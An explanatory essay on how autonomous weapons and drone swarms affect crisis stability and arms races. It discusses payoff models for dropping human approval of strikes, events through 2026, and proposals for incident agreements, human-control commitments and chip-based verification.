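States can also compete over how quickly their weapons decide. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected this competition to start easily. The technology for autonomous weapons comes largely from civilian industry, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state program. For example, the price of the laser sensors that guide self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Software is also easy to copy or steal, so a leader's advantage would be short-lived.

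Altmann and Sauer thought that speed would push people out of decisions, because a drone that waits for a distant operator's approval would lose to one that doesn't. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions on their own, except against threats too fast for people to handle, such as cyberattacks. But he added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

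A small example shows why such restraint is hard to keep. Suppose two states' drones face each other in a crisis, and each government can either require a person to approve every shot or drop this check. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning a clash. If only one drops the check, it wins 70 percent of the time. Winning adds 100 to a state's payoff, an accidental war subtracts 200 from each side's payoff, and each state that drops the check raises the risk of such a war by 5 percentage points. The table shows the first state's expected payoffs.

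| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps the check | 50 | 20 |
| First state drops the check | 60 | 30 |

Each state does better by dropping the human check whatever its rival does, so both drop it and each ends up with a payoff of 30 instead of 50. They would keep it if an accidental war meant a loss of more than 400. Governments may therefore accept human control of nuclear launches but resist it for drones. If they trust their software too much and think that dropping the check adds only 1 percentage point of risk, they would keep it only if the loss exceeded 2,000.

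When both sides remove the human check, their programs react to each other in ways nobody can test beforehand. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each programmed to counterattack within a split second because it might not survive a first blow. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could set them off. In the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, by contrast, people usually had at least 10 minutes to check. Altmann and Sauer also cite a harmless civilian case from 2011, in which two booksellers' pricing programs responded to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon cost $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in. After the stock market's flash crash, regulators could improve the automatic brakes on trading, but no authority can impose such brakes on two hostile armies.

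*When Speed Kills*, a 2019 paper by Horowitz, examines the same problem. GovAI's summary of his talk on the paper, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, says that autonomous weapons matter for stability because of their greater speed and reduced human control. Grauer (2020), who reviewed the journal issue containing the paper in *Article Review 137*, described its conclusions as more cautious than Altmann and Sauer's. Horowitz thought that speed might tempt a state to strike first, but that doubts about its own weapons, and about how the enemy's weapons would respond, could deter it. An arms race would follow if fear of what rivals were building outweighed officers' reluctance to use unproven systems. He thought this unlikely in the short term and was less sure about the long term.

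A state may also fear fast weapons that it doesn't have. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that a state facing such weapons would fear sudden, crippling attacks and feel pressure to strike first, whereas Altmann and Sauer expected swarms to escalate a crisis only when both sides had them. The same fear might escalate a war that had already begun, even to nuclear use. In Laird's example, NATO sends swarms against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. NATO only wants to drive back an invasion, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Russian leaders could think that NATO was trying to disarm them. Laird also warns that autonomous weapons might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack, when diplomats would read it as an offer to talk.

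### What has happened since

Events have confirmed some of these expectations better than others. Drones have spread as Altmann and Sauer predicted. They counted ten countries with armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and by 2026 Iran could fire thousands of drones.

Militaries have begun moving toward autonomy, but jamming may have driven this more than the need for speed. Ukraine's drones, for example, switched to AI after losing their signal. Governments are also organizing for autonomous war. In September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

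Conventional attacks have also reached nuclear forces, as Altmann and Sauer feared. Ukraine raided Russia's bombers. India attacked Pakistani infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons, but two cases are too few to show that such attacks are safe, particularly against a state with a small arsenal.

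No publicly known war has started because two swarms misread each other. The closest known call came from a false intelligence report generated by AI. It nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). It is hard to judge from that phrase how close the two countries came, but the incident suggests that keeping a person in charge of the weapons isn't enough if AI has given that person false information.

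Laird's forecast about Russia has been less accurate. Laird expected Russia to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. Russia has kept investing in both, but it has also used huge numbers of drones in Ukraine, most of them much simpler than the swarms Laird had in mind.

### When more weapons make both sides safer

Schelling's arithmetic showed that an arms race does not always harm crisis stability. Much depends on how many of the new weapons would survive an attack and how much their owner would lose by waiting. The table compares three forces that the weaker state might build.

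| Force | Warheads before an attack | Chance of losing each launcher | Warheads left afterward | Warheads lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 silos with 10 warheads each | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 100 trucks with 1 warhead each | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 30 well-hidden launchers with 1 warhead each | 30 | 10% | 27 | 3 |

The silos are the most dangerous choice for both sides. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses 20 to destroy about 90, so the leading state has a lot to gain by striking first. The weaker state knows this and has a strong reason to fire before it loses them. The 30 hidden launchers carry fewer than a third as many warheads as the silos, but after an attack the weaker state could retaliate with almost three times as many, so neither side gains much by striking first. For similar reasons, Cold War negotiators concentrated on reducing missiles that carried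 several warheads. A leading state that judged its rival only by the number of warheads would worry more about the silos, even though more warheads would survive on the hidden launchers.

In the journal issue that Grauer reviews, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find that when both sides build up their cyber forces, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. They suggest that drone swarms may follow this pattern, while precision missiles mostly help the attacker at any scale. Suppose a border has 10 crossing points. If each side has 5 units, the defender leaves half of the crossings open and the attacker can choose one of them. If each side has 10, the defender can cover every crossing. An arms race in such weapons would be most dangerous in its early years, when each side has enough to attack but too few to defend everywhere.

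### Protecting retaliatory forces

A weaker state can hide and disperse its forces without anyone's permission. This is the most reliable remedy because it reduces both the weaker state's pressure to use its forces before losing them and the leading state's temptation to strike first. But the leading state may still see the new forces as a threat, as the reaction to China's silos shows.

The leading state can help by limiting what it builds to threaten the weaker state's forces. Zhang thinks the size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on which missile defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds. Such restraint would directly reduce the weaker state's fear, but the leading state would have to give up an advantage. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement between the major powers to keep swarms away from each other and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but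 thought it unlikely because governments would not want to give up so much military capability.

Existing arms control offers little help. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. On November 19, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits.

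China also has a strategic reason to refuse a simple cap. Suppose a treaty held it to 100 launchers when the United States could destroy 90 percent of them. If American tracking then improved to 99 percent, China's expected retaliation would fall from 10 launchers to 1, and the treaty would forbid it to build more. A cap is safe for the weaker state only if the treaty also limits the means of finding and hitting its weapons. Heather Williams, another contributor to the issue that Grauer reviews, similarly argues that fixed, equal limits on hypersonic missiles would not address why states want them.

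### Keeping people in control

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that France and Britain have made similar commitments. Such promises mainly reduce the fear of an accidental first strike, which gives each side less reason to act on a doubtful warning. They hardly change what either side would gain from a deliberate first strike, and the states most tempted by automatic retaliation are the least likely to sign them.

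Trump and Xi went further, at least in words, in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be checked, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

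Even if both governments keep this promise, it may not slow the race in speed, since an officer who launches a swarm and lets it choose its targets for the next hour has still taken part in the decision. The Arms Control Association makes a similar complaint about keeping a "human in the loop" for nuclear launches, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to account. It suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI from initiating steps toward nuclear use in a command system. It also wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders more time, but only a state whose forces could survive an attack can safely wait.

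### Explaining accidents

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and agree on a way to discuss accidents. This addresses both sides' fear of a first strike, because a government whose drone fires by mistake needs to convince the other side that it was a mistake before that side responds.

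Such a message gives little reassurance by itself, because an attacker could send the same one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a shot was deliberate. If 90 percent of innocent states would call it an accident, but so would 60 percent of attackers, the message lowers that chance only to 40 percent. If earlier notifications and shared records made lying harder, so that only 20 percent of attackers would try it, the chance would fall to 18 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the two sides tell each other in peacetime, when, as Horowitz says, the agreement would work best. However, disclosure may help a rival improve its own systems.

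The United States and China have taken a first step. The American summary of Xi's September 2026 visit to the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks, but neither has any means of verification or enforcement. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 that the United States used to avoid misjudgments during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But governments can easily abandon voluntary measures when relations worsen. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document.

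At the Shenzhen summit, Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. The states with the most fragile nuclear forces, such as North Korea, would not be part of it.

### Checking software

Arms control has usually depended on counting objects such as silos and missiles, using satellites or inspectors. But the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a single software setting, and Altmann and Sauer point out that the two can look identical from outside. No state would let a rival inspect the code that runs its weapons, and a state that did could change the code again within minutes.

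One proposal is to check the weapons' records after the fact. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that stored all the data passing between the machine and its operators. If one state suspected another of letting a machine choose its targets, it could ask for the relevant records, which would go to an international organization in encrypted form. This could deter cheating by a government that cares about its reputation. It would do less to reassure a government in the middle of a crisis, because an investigation would come after the attack.

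In 2017, Altmann and Sauer saw a good opportunity for the treaty they wanted, a ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people, because no government openly argued for deploying such weapons. That opportunity has narrowed. In Geneva on November 21, 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to write an international instrument on these weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and any member can block them because the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they spread, while leaving other military lasers alone.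 Armies gave up little by accepting that ban, but they may lose battles if they give up fast drones.

Hardware may eventually make software easier to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose adding a second processor to advanced AI chips that could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip. Two hostile blocs could each build a version of this processor and put both in the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would test a random sample of the finished chips. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, but less than a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100.

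The proposal covers the most powerful chips, which are used in data centers, so it would suit an agreement on the race to advanced AI better than one on drones. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could still obtain small amounts of computing power outside the system, and a drone may need only a small amount to recognize a truck in a forest.
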